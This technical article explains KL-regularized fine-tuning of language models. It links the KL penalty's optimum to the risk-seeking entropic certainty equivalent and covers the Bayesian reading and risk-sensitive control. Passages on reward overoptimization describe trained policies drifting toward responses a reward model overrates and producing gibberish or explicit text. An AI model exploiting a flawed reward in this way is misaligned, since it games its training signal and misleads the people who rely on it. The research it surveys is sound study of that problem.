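# The attitude to risk implicit in KL-regularized reward maximization

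## Background: the KL penalty and attitudes to risk

KL-regularized reward maximization is a method for fine-tuning language models, which means training them further after they have learned to predict text. Developers score the model's responses with a number called the reward and train the model to score well on average. They also subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probability distribution over responses differs from that of a fixed earlier model.

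In economics and decision theory, an attitude to risk describes how much average gain someone would give up for a more certain outcome, or for a less certain one. Engineers adopted the KL penalty for practical reasons that had little to do with risk, but its mathematics matches that of a well-studied attitude to risk. Interpreting this match requires some knowledge of both subjects.

### The objective

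A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores, call a rule for choosing actions, such as π, a policy. Here π is the policy being trained. The reference policy π0 stays fixed and is usually the model at the start of this stage of training.

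The reward r(x, y) may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. For qualities that no program can check, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its scores then serve as the reward. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, write in this form:

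P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

A response that scores one point above its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points above it should win 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. Human comparisons therefore leave the zero point of the reward undetermined.

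For a single prompt, the KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π0), where KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x))].

E_π means the average over responses drawn from π, and training maximizes the average of J over many prompts. With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

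Suppose a policy confines itself to a set of responses that the reference produces with probability q, and keeps their relative frequencies. The divergence is then log(1/q) nats. Giving up half of the reference's output produces a divergence of 0.69 nats. Always giving a response that the reference gives one time in a thousand produces 6.9 nats, which is a penalty of 0.69 units of reward at β = 0.1. If the reference never gives the response, the divergence is infinite and no finite reward can offset the penalty. The divergence is also asymmetric, because it is an average over the responses π produces. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty is large where the new model puts substantial probability on text that was improbable under the reference. Dropping a response that the reference gives can add little to the penalty.

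Training code samples responses instead of summing over every possible one, and it penalizes each sampled response by β times the logarithm of its probability ratio. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup in which the reward model's score comes at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied at each token.

### What the penalty is for

OpenAI researchers brought the KL penalty into RLHF for pretrained language models, adapting earlier work on dialogue and sequence generation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction, in a happy tone for one and a vividly descriptive tone for the other. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a reward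 model on their choices. The penalty encouraged variety and kept the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. In the style tasks it was also part of the task definition, since the labelers judged style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

For the happy continuations, the team adjusted β to hold the divergence near 10 nats. At that divergence, the tuned model gave its own 24-token continuations, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times the probability that the original model gave them.

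Without a penalty, training against an automatic classifier of positive reviews produced gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Lambert reports that the same failure appears in newer models as repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is readable but reaches a wildly wrong answer. A coding bug at OpenAI separated the penalty's effect on fluency from the effect of the reward. The bug flipped the sign of both, and overnight the model learned to write sexually explicit text in good English, although labelers had been told to rate such text very low. The penalty protects fluency, but it contains no information about whether the reward favors the right text.

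The concern about reward errors is statistical, because a reward model learns from a limited sample of text, usually from the reference policy or something near it, and its scores elsewhere are extrapolation. A policy trained toward high scores will drift toward good responses and also toward responses that the reward model overrates. To measure this drift, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxies on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, while the proxy's score kept improving.

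How far a policy can usefully go depends on how much preference data stands behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modeled the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the gain in true reward over the reference cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

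where K is the divergence in nats, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever runs out first, divergence or data, sets the limit. Their advice is to let K grow like log(pM), and on that rule ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. In their experiments a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a straight line in M for 57%. A curve in log M did almost as well as the first (99.0%), so the experiment is better evidence that the returns to data diminish very fast than that they follow a square root.

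However, the penalty does not correct a bad reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that adding it raised the proxy score attainable at a given divergence, with no measurable gain in gold reward at that divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a penalized policy still maximizes the flawed proxy, but over a smaller region, which limits the damage. The same paper notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models drops the penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still included one as of 2026.

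The KL penalty also helps preserve variety. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a policy that maximizes only expected reward can do no better than to give the top-scoring response every time. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a doctoral thesis, describes the result as a model of minimal entropy that produces a small set of top-scoring texts. When the reward summarizes divided human opinion, this collapse drops the minority's preference. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, the unpenalized optimum always gives the first.

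The penalty preserves variety, but how much it hurts performance varies widely by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests on a model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, β = 0.3 kept the diversity score at 0.93, close to the untrained model's 0.91, and the model still found a correct solution within eight attempts 82.5% of the time. On MathIR, the same coefficient cut that success rate to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that replays solutions found earlier in training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for such differences: staying near the reference model helps when that model is already capable and hinders learning when it is weak. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that even with the penalty, the objective itself can favor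 collapse when β is very small and the network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly.

### Risk and the certainty equivalent

The expected value of a bet is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails has an expected value of 50. A risk-neutral agent cares only about expected value, so it will trade this bet for any sure sum above 50 and for none below it.

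Most people would trade a gamble for a sure amount smaller than its expected value. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, allows for this by assigning each outcome x a utility u(x) and ranking gambles by their average utility, E[u(X)]. A gamble's certainty equivalent (CE) is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble, so u(CE) = E[u(X)]. The agent is risk-averse if u is concave, meaning that each further unit adds less utility than the one before, and risk-seeking if u is convex, meaning that each further unit adds more.

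| Agent | Utility of x | Expected utility of the coin | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | x | 50 | 50 |
| Risk-averse | √x | 5 | 25 |
| Risk-seeking | x² | 5,000 | 70.7 |

Offered a sure 40, the averse agent in the table takes it. The seeking agent would turn down 70.

One family of utility functions matters more than any other for the KL penalty. Exponential utility has the form

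u(x) = (exp(κx) − 1) / κ,

where κ is the risk coefficient: positive for a risk-seeking agent, negative for a risk-averse one, and in the limit at zero u(x) is just x. Solving u(CE) = E[u(X)] gives the entropic certainty equivalent,

CE = (1/κ) log E[exp(κX)].

At κ = 0.02 the coin is worth 71.7, and at κ = −0.02 it is worth 28.3.

Constant absolute risk aversion distinguishes this family. Adding a fixed sum c to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent of every gamble by exactly c, because E[exp(κ(X + c))] = exp(κc) · E[exp(κX)], so no choice between gambles changes. By contrast, if the square-root agent already has 1,000, the coin toss adds 49.4 to its certainty equivalent instead of 25, and it now prefers the toss to the sure 40 it would have taken before. The exponential agent with κ = −0.02 takes the 40 in both cases. Under mild technical conditions, only linear and exponential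 utility have this property, a known result that *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* takes as its starting point.

Economists tend to regard an attitude to risk that doesn't change with wealth as unrealistic for people, who accept a given gamble more readily as they grow richer. But it is close to a requirement for a learned reward, because human comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point. If the attitude to risk changed with the zero point, it would depend on an arbitrary result of the reward model's training.

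### Variance, tails and the choice of quantity

If X follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the entropic certainty equivalent is exactly μ + κσ²/2, so the agent trades mean against variance (the average squared distance from the mean) at a constant rate. The textbook chapter *13.4 Risk Aversion* derives the risk-averse case and shows that a similar approximation holds for any smooth utility function when the variance is small. For the coin, which has variance 2,500, the formula and the exact calculation both give 52.5 at κ = 0.002, but at κ = 0.02 the formula gives 75 and the exact value is 71.7.

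For larger gambles, the tails (the rare extreme outcomes) can outweigh everything else. A lottery that pays 400 with probability 2% and about 42.86 otherwise has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, the same as the coin. The agent with κ = 0.02 would pay 71.7 for the coin but 206 for the lottery. The lottery's mirror image, which costs 300 with probability 2% and pays about 57.14 otherwise, has the same mean and variance, yet an agent with κ = −0.02 would pay 106 to get rid of it.

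A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst x% of cases. With x = 2, it is −300 for the overturned lottery and 0 for the coin.

An attitude to risk is always an attitude over some quantity, so calling someone risk-averse is incomplete without naming the quantity. In *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of the 1964 paper behind the standard measure of risk aversion, Pratt (2013) dealt with utility functions for money. The square-root agent is risk-averse over money but risk-neutral over utility. The coin offers utilities of 0 and 10, and the agent values it at their average, 5. Every expected-utility maximizer is risk-neutral over utility by construction, because it values a gamble at its average utility.

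The same point applies to trained systems. If a developer rewards a trading program with the square root of its profit, a policy that maximizes average reward is risk-neutral over reward and risk-averse over money. If the developer instead rewards the square of the profit (losses aside), the policy that maximizes average reward is still risk-neutral over reward but risk-seeking over money. A system might likewise be risk-neutral over reward and risk-averse over computing time, or over any other resource whose relationship to reward is nonlinear.

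The KL-regularized objective J appears to be risk-neutral over reward. Its first term is the mean reward, and its second term, the divergence, does not contain reward. Two policies with the same mean reward and the same divergence therefore get the same value of J, even if the rewards of one vary much more. It is not obvious, then, where an attitude to risk could enter.

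## The identity that links the KL penalty to exponential utility

Maximizing J introduces the attitude to risk, because the highest value of J that any policy can reach has the same formula as the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility function.

### Derivation

For a fixed prompt, E0 denotes an average over responses drawn from the reference policy π0. Exponential tilting turns π0 into a new policy π* by multiplying the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

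π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E0[exp(r/β)]

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π0(y)).

Now substitute this into J(π) = E_π[r] − β E_π[log(π/π0)]. The constant β log Z comes out of the average. The two logarithms combine, because log(π*/π0) − log(π/π0) = −log(π/π*), and what remains is

J(π) = β log E0[exp(r/β)] − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a divergence from the tilted policy π*, whereas the original penalty was a divergence from π0. A KL divergence is never negative: since log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, the average of log(π*/π) under π cannot exceed zero. It equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. So J has a single maximizer, π*, and its maximum is

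max J = β log E0[exp(r/β)].

This is the entropic certainty equivalent, (1/κ) log E[exp(κX)], where X is the reward of a response drawn from the reference and κ = 1/β is the risk coefficient. Since β is positive, so is κ, which is the risk-seeking case. A smaller β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference and increases κ.

The derivation requires E0[exp(r/β)] to be finite. That holds whenever the reward has an upper limit, though some heavy-tailed rewards violate it. Otherwise the identity is very general. A lemma in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) covers every policy for bounded rewards, including policies at infinite divergence from the reference, for which both sides equal minus infinity. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the identity to complete reasoning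 traces, so y can be thousands of tokens long. (Sequences in which an environment responds between the agent's steps need more care.)

Mathematicians call the formula for the maximum the Gibbs variational principle. A companion formula, which recovers the KL divergence by maximizing over functions instead of distributions, is named after Donsker and Varadhan, and many papers use that name for both. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the principle and several related results using only the fact that KL divergence is non-negative. He also traces the principle's repeated discovery. Kappen and Todorov reached the exponential form of the optimal policy in control theory in the mid-2000s, Ziebart reached it in reinforcement learning in 2010, and researchers fine-tuning language models then largely rediscovered it.

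### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 5, and the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, for a mean reward of 0.9. At β = 1 the tilted weights are 0.5 · e⁰ = 0.5, 0.4 · e¹ = 1.09 and 0.1 · e⁵ = 14.84. They add up to Z = 16.43, so the maximum of J is log 16.43 = 2.80. Dividing each weight by Z gives the optimal probabilities, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90. The optimal policy has a mean reward of 4.58 and a divergence of 1.78 nats from the reference, so its J is 4.58 − 1.78 = 2.80, which matches log Z.

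| β | Probabilities of rewards 0, 1, 5 | Mean reward | Variance of reward | KL from reference (nats) | Maximum of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the reference itself) | 0.500, 0.400, 0.100 | 0.90 | 2.09 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.397, 0.388, 0.216 | 1.47 | 3.63 | 0.06 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.210, 0.277, 0.512 | 2.84 | 5.03 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.030, 0.066, 0.903 | 4.58 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.000, 0.001, 0.998 | 4.99 | 0.03 | 2.29 | 3.85 |

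The last column goes from the reference's mean reward at infinite β toward the largest reward, 5, as β goes to zero. The entropic certainty equivalent has these limits in general, and Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017) prove in *Particle Value Functions* that it never decreases as κ rises.

A policy's J is below the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*. At β = 1, a policy that always gives the best response has a reward of 5 and a KL penalty of log 10 = 2.30, so J = 2.70, about 0.10 below the maximum. Its divergence from π* is log(1/0.903), which is also 0.10. For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends reward minus KL penalty as a metric for comparing training methods. On a given task with a fixed β, a higher J means a smaller divergence from the optimal policy, even if nobody can compute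 that policy.

The reference policy has J = 0.90, which is 1.90 below the optimum. This shortfall equals β · KL(π0‖π*), and it is the amount by which the certainty equivalent exceeds the reference's mean reward. Adding the KL penalty on π* gives the whole rise in mean reward, 1.90 + 1.78 = 3.68, from 0.90 to 4.58. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that the reward gained at the optimum is β times the sum of the two KL divergences, one in each direction. It also rewrites the gain as a covariance under the reference, so developers can estimate it from the reference's samples before training.

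### Mean, variance and higher terms

The logarithm of E0[exp(tr)] is a power series in t whose coefficients are the cumulants of the reward, each divided by a factorial. The first cumulant is the mean μ, the next is the variance σ², and the third, k₃, is the average of (r − μ)³, which is positive when the distribution stretches further above its mean than below it. Setting t = 1/β and multiplying by β gives

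β log E0[exp(r/β)] = μ + σ²/(2β) + k₃/(6β²) + …

In the example, μ = 0.9, σ² = 2.09 and k₃ = 6.53. At β = 5, the mean and variance terms give 1.109, and adding the third cumulant gives 1.153, close to the exact value of 1.157. At β = 1, the expansion is inaccurate. It gives 1.95 after two terms, 3.03 after three and 3.68 after four, while the exact value is 2.80. The objective is therefore well described as the mean plus a bonus for variance when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards. When β is small, the certainty equivalent depends mostly on the best responses and how rarely the reference produces them.

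Variance also sets the speed at which the optimal policy improves. Let t = 1/β and let π_t be the policy tilted with that t. Raising t slightly changes the probability of each response in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the current mean:

dπ_t(y)/dt = π_t(y) · (r(y) − E_t[r])

Multiplying by r(y) and summing over responses gives

dE_t[r]/dt = E_t[r²] − (E_t[r])² = Var_t(r).

Expected reward thus rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy. In the table, that variance is 2.09 at the start and rises to 5.03 at β = 2, when the policy gives the best response about half the time. By β = 0.5 it is close to zero because nearly every response earns 5, so lowering β further raises expected reward very little.

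The divergence also grows, at a rate of t times the variance. Dividing the reward's growth rate by the divergence's shows that, at the optimum, reward increases by 1/t = β units per additional nat of divergence. The policy therefore moves away from the reference until the marginal gain in reward equals the marginal KL penalty, the usual condition for an optimum.

### What the certainty equivalent values

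J doesn't favor policies with more variable rewards, despite the risk-seeking label. Suppose the reference policy gives four responses equally often, with rewards 0, 5, 5 and 10. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the responses with rewards 0 and 10 has J = 5 − 0.69β, as does one that splits it evenly between the two responses with reward 5.

Variance in reward under the reference policy raises the certainty equivalent. If all four responses scored 5, the maximum of J would be 5 for every β. With rewards of 0, 10, 5 and 5, which have the same mean, the maximum is 6.20 at β = 5. The spread raises the maximum because the policy can shift probability toward the responses with higher rewards.

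A person with exponential utility values spread for a different reason. The agent with κ = 0.02 valued the fair coin toss at 71.7 instead of 50 purely as a matter of taste. Now suppose that a reference model gives a 100-point response and a 0-point response equally often, and that developers train it with β = 50. The maximum of J is again 71.7, but here training changes the odds. The trained policy gives the 100-point response 88% of the time, which raises the mean reward to 88.1, and the KL penalty subtracts 16.4.

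Work on bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited resources for thinking, interprets the formula this way, with the penalty representing the effort of working out what to do. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) substitutes the optimal policy into the objective and calls the result the certainty equivalent of the decision problem. It observes that an agent with more control over the outcome values the problem more highly. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) defines the certainty equivalent as the guaranteed utility that would leave the agent indifferent between accepting it and going on to make the decision, taking into account the effort of deliberation. Under both definitions, the certainty equivalent is the value the agent places on being able to choose.

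Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out that tilted probabilities can represent either the choices of an actor with limited resources or the distorted beliefs of an observer. For the observer, a positive coefficient means optimism, and as it grows, the observer comes to expect only the best outcome. The formula is the same whether an agent makes good outcomes more likely or only believes they are more likely. Which interpretation applies depends on whether the agent controls the randomness.

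KL-regularized fine-tuning is risk-seeking because the policy subject to the KL penalty is chosen to maximize reward. If an opponent instead chose the distribution over the three responses in the worked example to minimize E_π[r] + β · KL(π‖π0), the result would be risk-averse. The minimum is −β log E0[exp(−r/β)], the certainty equivalent with κ = −1/β. At β = 1 it is 0.43, well below the reference's mean of 0.90. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) states the principle for both signs of κ, and *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the direction of optimization determines the attitude to risk.

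Nor does training under this objective have to make rewards more variable. In the worked example the variance rises and then collapses. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², tilting produces another normal distribution with mean μ + σ²/β and the same variance. With σ = 1 and β = 0.2, the mean moves up by five standard deviations, at a divergence of 12.5 nats, and the spread doesn't change at all. (A real model has a best response, so its variance must eventually fall.)

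In this normal case the gain in reward is σ√(2K), where K is the divergence in nats. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues proved has the same form when preference data are plentiful. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a square root of the divergence also bounds the gain for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For normal rewards, each of the two divergences in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' exact formula equals σ²/(2β²), so the formula reduces to the square root. Their claim that it disproves the square-root law is therefore too strong in this case. For other reward distributions, including the three-response example, the square root is only a bound or an approximation.

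### The Bayesian reading

The same identity also has an interpretation that doesn't involve attitudes to risk. In Bayesian inference, a prior distribution describes what someone believes before seeing evidence, and a likelihood gives the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the updated belief. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for π* has this form. The reference is the prior, π* is the posterior, and exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, so a small β corresponds to strong evidence.

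The evidence is an invented event, O = 1, meaning "this response is optimal". Its probability given a response is exp(r/β). Since a probability cannot exceed one, Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) meets this condition by shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero, which does not change π*.

A simple sampling procedure makes the invented event concrete. Draw a response from the reference, accept it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward, and otherwise draw again. Accepted responses follow π* exactly. In the worked example at β = 1, the procedure always accepts the 5-point response, accepts the 1-point response 1.8% of the time and accepts the 0-point response 0.7% of the time. Overall it accepts 11% of draws, so it needs about nine draws on average. *Information-Theoretic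 Bounded Rationality* analyzes this procedure, and its formula for the acceptance rate can be rearranged into a compact expression for the certainty equivalent:

max J = r_max − β log(average number of draws)

The certainty equivalent is the best available reward minus a term that is larger when good responses are harder to find by sampling from the reference. In the example, it is 5 − log 9.03 = 2.80.

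For a general policy π, J/β (with the shifted rewards) is the evidence lower bound. It never exceeds log P(O = 1), the log-probability of the evidence, and the difference is KL(π‖π*). Adjusting π to raise this bound is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute.

How literally to take the Bayesian reading depends on the reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At β = 0.5, the weight exp(r/β) is the square of that probability, as if every text had to pass two independent checks. Most rewards are not log-probabilities, so Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood.

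Rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model are an intermediate case. The difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so tilting multiplies the reference's odds by the human odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose that 51% of people prefer one of two answers and that the reference gives both equally often. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the preferred answer 51% of the time, the same as the share of people who prefer it. This rises to 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

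Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. The output collapses without the divergence term, while methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work about as well as KL-regularized training, even though they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues infer that KL-regularized training works because it matches a distribution. They also find it useful in practice to separate choosing the target π* from approximating it, because a badly chosen target and a poor approximation to a good one need different fixes.

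The identity makes both descriptions exact, so it can't settle this argument. The answer depends largely on what the model is for. Someone who wants a faithful sample of human-like text, adjusted in one respect, has a reason to want a posterior. But if the goal is a decision-maker that takes the best action, there is no obvious reason to want random choices, and one could reward variety directly if it mattered. In that case the reference is useful mainly as protection against errors in the reward.

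Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian view does not explain why reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. Tilting a normally distributed reward produces exactly this relationship. This is only a partial explanation, because a policy partway through training need not be a tilted version of the reference.

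That caveat also applies to the risk-seeking interpretation, because the certainty equivalent is the value of J at an optimum that training may not reach. Fan notes that common algorithms optimize surrogates for the KL-regularized objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses the Bayesian reading, expresses doubt that the formal result holds when developers constrain divergence only implicitly, such as by stopping training early. It treats such limiting results as only suggestive of practice in any case.

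Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the shortfall on a safety task and a summarization task by estimating the highest reward attainable at each divergence. Drawing several responses from the reference and keeping the best came close to that limit. The widely used training algorithms proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reached a substantially lower reward at the same divergence. A policy below the limit has a J below the certainty equivalent at every β.

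## Risk-sensitive control over many steps

The identity for the maximum of J treats a whole response as a single draw. Control theorists had worked with the same formula since the early 1970s in a harder setting, where an agent acts repeatedly and chance affects the result of each action. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a and collects a reward r(s, a). The next state s′ is drawn from a distribution P(s′|s, a) that depends only on the current state and action.

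Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to maximize the certainty equivalent of the total reward in a Markov decision process when the risk coefficient κ is constant. They gave one procedure for processes of finite length and another that finds the best fixed decision rule for processes that never end. The agent cannot reweight the random outcomes of its actions, so κ reflects its own preference about risk, as it does for a gambler valuing a coin toss.

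### The risk-sensitive Bellman equation

A risk-neutral agent can plan by working backward from the last step. Let V_t(s) be the highest expected reward attainable from step t onward, starting in state s. The Bellman equation links each step to the next:

V_t(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)] }

The risk-sensitive version replaces the average over next states with the entropic certainty equivalent:

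V_t(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + (1/κ) log E[exp(κ V_{t+1}(s′))] }

V_t(s) is the certainty equivalent of all the reward still to come. The exponential at each step cancels the logarithm from the step after it, so the nested certainty equivalents reduce to a single one for the whole sequence.

Backward planning determines what to do at step 3 before the reward from steps 1 and 2 is known. With exponential utility, that reward doesn't affect the choice, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome never changes the ranking of gambles. The reward already collected only multiplies the utility by a common factor: exp(κ(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)) = exp(κ(r₁ + r₂)) · exp(κr₃).

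Suppose a fair coin first pays 0 or 10, and the agent then chooses between a sure 4 and a second coin with the same payoffs. At κ = −0.2, the second coin has a certainty equivalent of 2.83 whatever the first coin paid, so the agent always takes the 4, and the whole problem is worth 2.83 + 4 = 6.83. An agent whose utility is the square root of the total also takes the 4 if the first coin paid 0. But if it paid 10, the agent tosses the second coin, because the average of √10 and √20 is 3.82 and √14 is only 3.74. Planning this agent's second choice therefore requires knowing the result of the first toss.

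Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that only the exponential family has this advantage, with the ordinary mean as its limit at κ = 0. They asked which continuous criteria for ranking distributions of total reward backward planning always optimizes exactly. Such a criterion must have two properties. First, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must preserve their order. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the criterion then ranks gambles by expected utility. Second, adding a fixed sum to both gambles must not reverse their order. This is constant absolute risk aversion again, and it leaves only linear and exponential utility. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give the same condition for certainty equivalents,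 that only the exponential family is compatible with rewards that add up from step to step.

The theorem still allows other attitudes to risk. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, handle general utility functions by adding a component to the state, which can record the reward so far. The square-root agent would then know how much reward it got from the first coin. Extending the state makes the planning problem much larger, and CVaR also requires it.

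Discounting also breaks the simple recursion. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ below one, so the effective risk coefficient for a gamble at that step is κγ^t. At γ = 0.9, it falls to about a tenth of its original size after 22 steps. The best action in a given state therefore depends on the time step, so the best policy is no longer a fixed rule. One can restrict the search to fixed rules, but *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) reports no earlier tabular learning algorithm (one that stores a separate value for each state and action) that finds the best of them.

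### Noise and breakdown in linear systems

Engineers know the theory best from the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, in which the state responds linearly to the control, the noise is normally distributed, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the control. Reward is minus the cost, so a risk-averse controller (κ < 0) gives extra weight to high costs.

When κ = 0, the best control is the same as it would be without noise. Control theorists call this the certainty equivalence principle, which is different from the certainty equivalent of a gamble. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, found that the principle fails under exponential utility because the best control, though still linear in the state, depends on the covariance of the noise. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, generalized the result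 and recovered a modified version of the principle, in which a variant of the Kalman filter estimates the state.

A single step is enough to show how noise enters the solution. The state is x, the controller applies u, and the next state is x + u + w, where w is normal noise with mean zero and variance W. The cost is half the square of u plus half the square of the next state. In this case, the general solution in Stanford's lecture notes *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* multiplies the weight on the next state by 1/(1 + κW). The results for W = 0.5 are as follows.

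| κ | Weight on the next state | Best control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.40x |
| 0 | 1 | −0.50x |
| −1 | 2 | −0.67x |
| −1.8 | 10 | −0.91x |
| −2 | Infinite | None: every control has infinite cost |

Noise adds the same amount to the average cost wherever the controller aims, so a risk-neutral controller can ignore it. But noise makes the cost vary more when the controller aims farther from zero. A risk-averse controller therefore corrects more strongly than a neutral one, and a risk-seeking controller corrects less strongly.

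The last row shows what control theorists call "neurotic breakdown". The exponential of the cost grows like exp(|κ|w²/2) for large noise, while the probability density of the noise shrinks like exp(−w²/(2W)). Once |κ|W reaches one, the growth is at least as fast as the shrinkage, and the average exponential cost is infinite. Every policy then has the same infinite cost, so the criterion can't be used to rank them. Breakdown can happen only when costs have no upper limit. It is the risk-averse counterpart of violating the condition that E0[exp(r/β)] be finite.

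Even well short of the threshold, more risk aversion can raise the average cost while barely reducing its spread. In a multi-step example in the Stanford notes, moving κ from 0 to −1.25 raised the average cost from 0.320 to 0.335 and cut its standard deviation from 0.387 to 0.354. Moving on to −2 raised the average to about 0.386, while the standard deviation fell only to 0.348. The certainty equivalent at κ = −2, which is sensitive to rare high costs, was 1.06, 0.79 and 0.74 for the three controllers, so most of the reduction came from the first move, to −1.25.

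### The sign rule

Jacobson also showed that his controllers solve two games, one cooperative and the other noncooperative. The general version of this result applies the identity for the KL penalty, and its mirror image for a minimizing opponent, to chance in the environment. Let P be the distribution of the next state and Q any alternative to it. For κ > 0,

(1/κ) log E_P[exp(κV)] = max_Q { E_Q[V] − (1/κ) · KL(Q‖P) },

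and for κ < 0,

(1/κ) log E_P[exp(κV)] = min_Q { E_Q[V] + (1/|κ|) · KL(Q‖P) }.

When κ is negative, an adversary changes the probabilities to hurt the agent and incurs a penalty of 1/|κ| for each nat of change. Rosas and colleagues substitute these formulas into the Bellman equation, which turns risk-averse planning into a game in which, at every step, the agent picks an action and the adversary picks the distribution of the next state.

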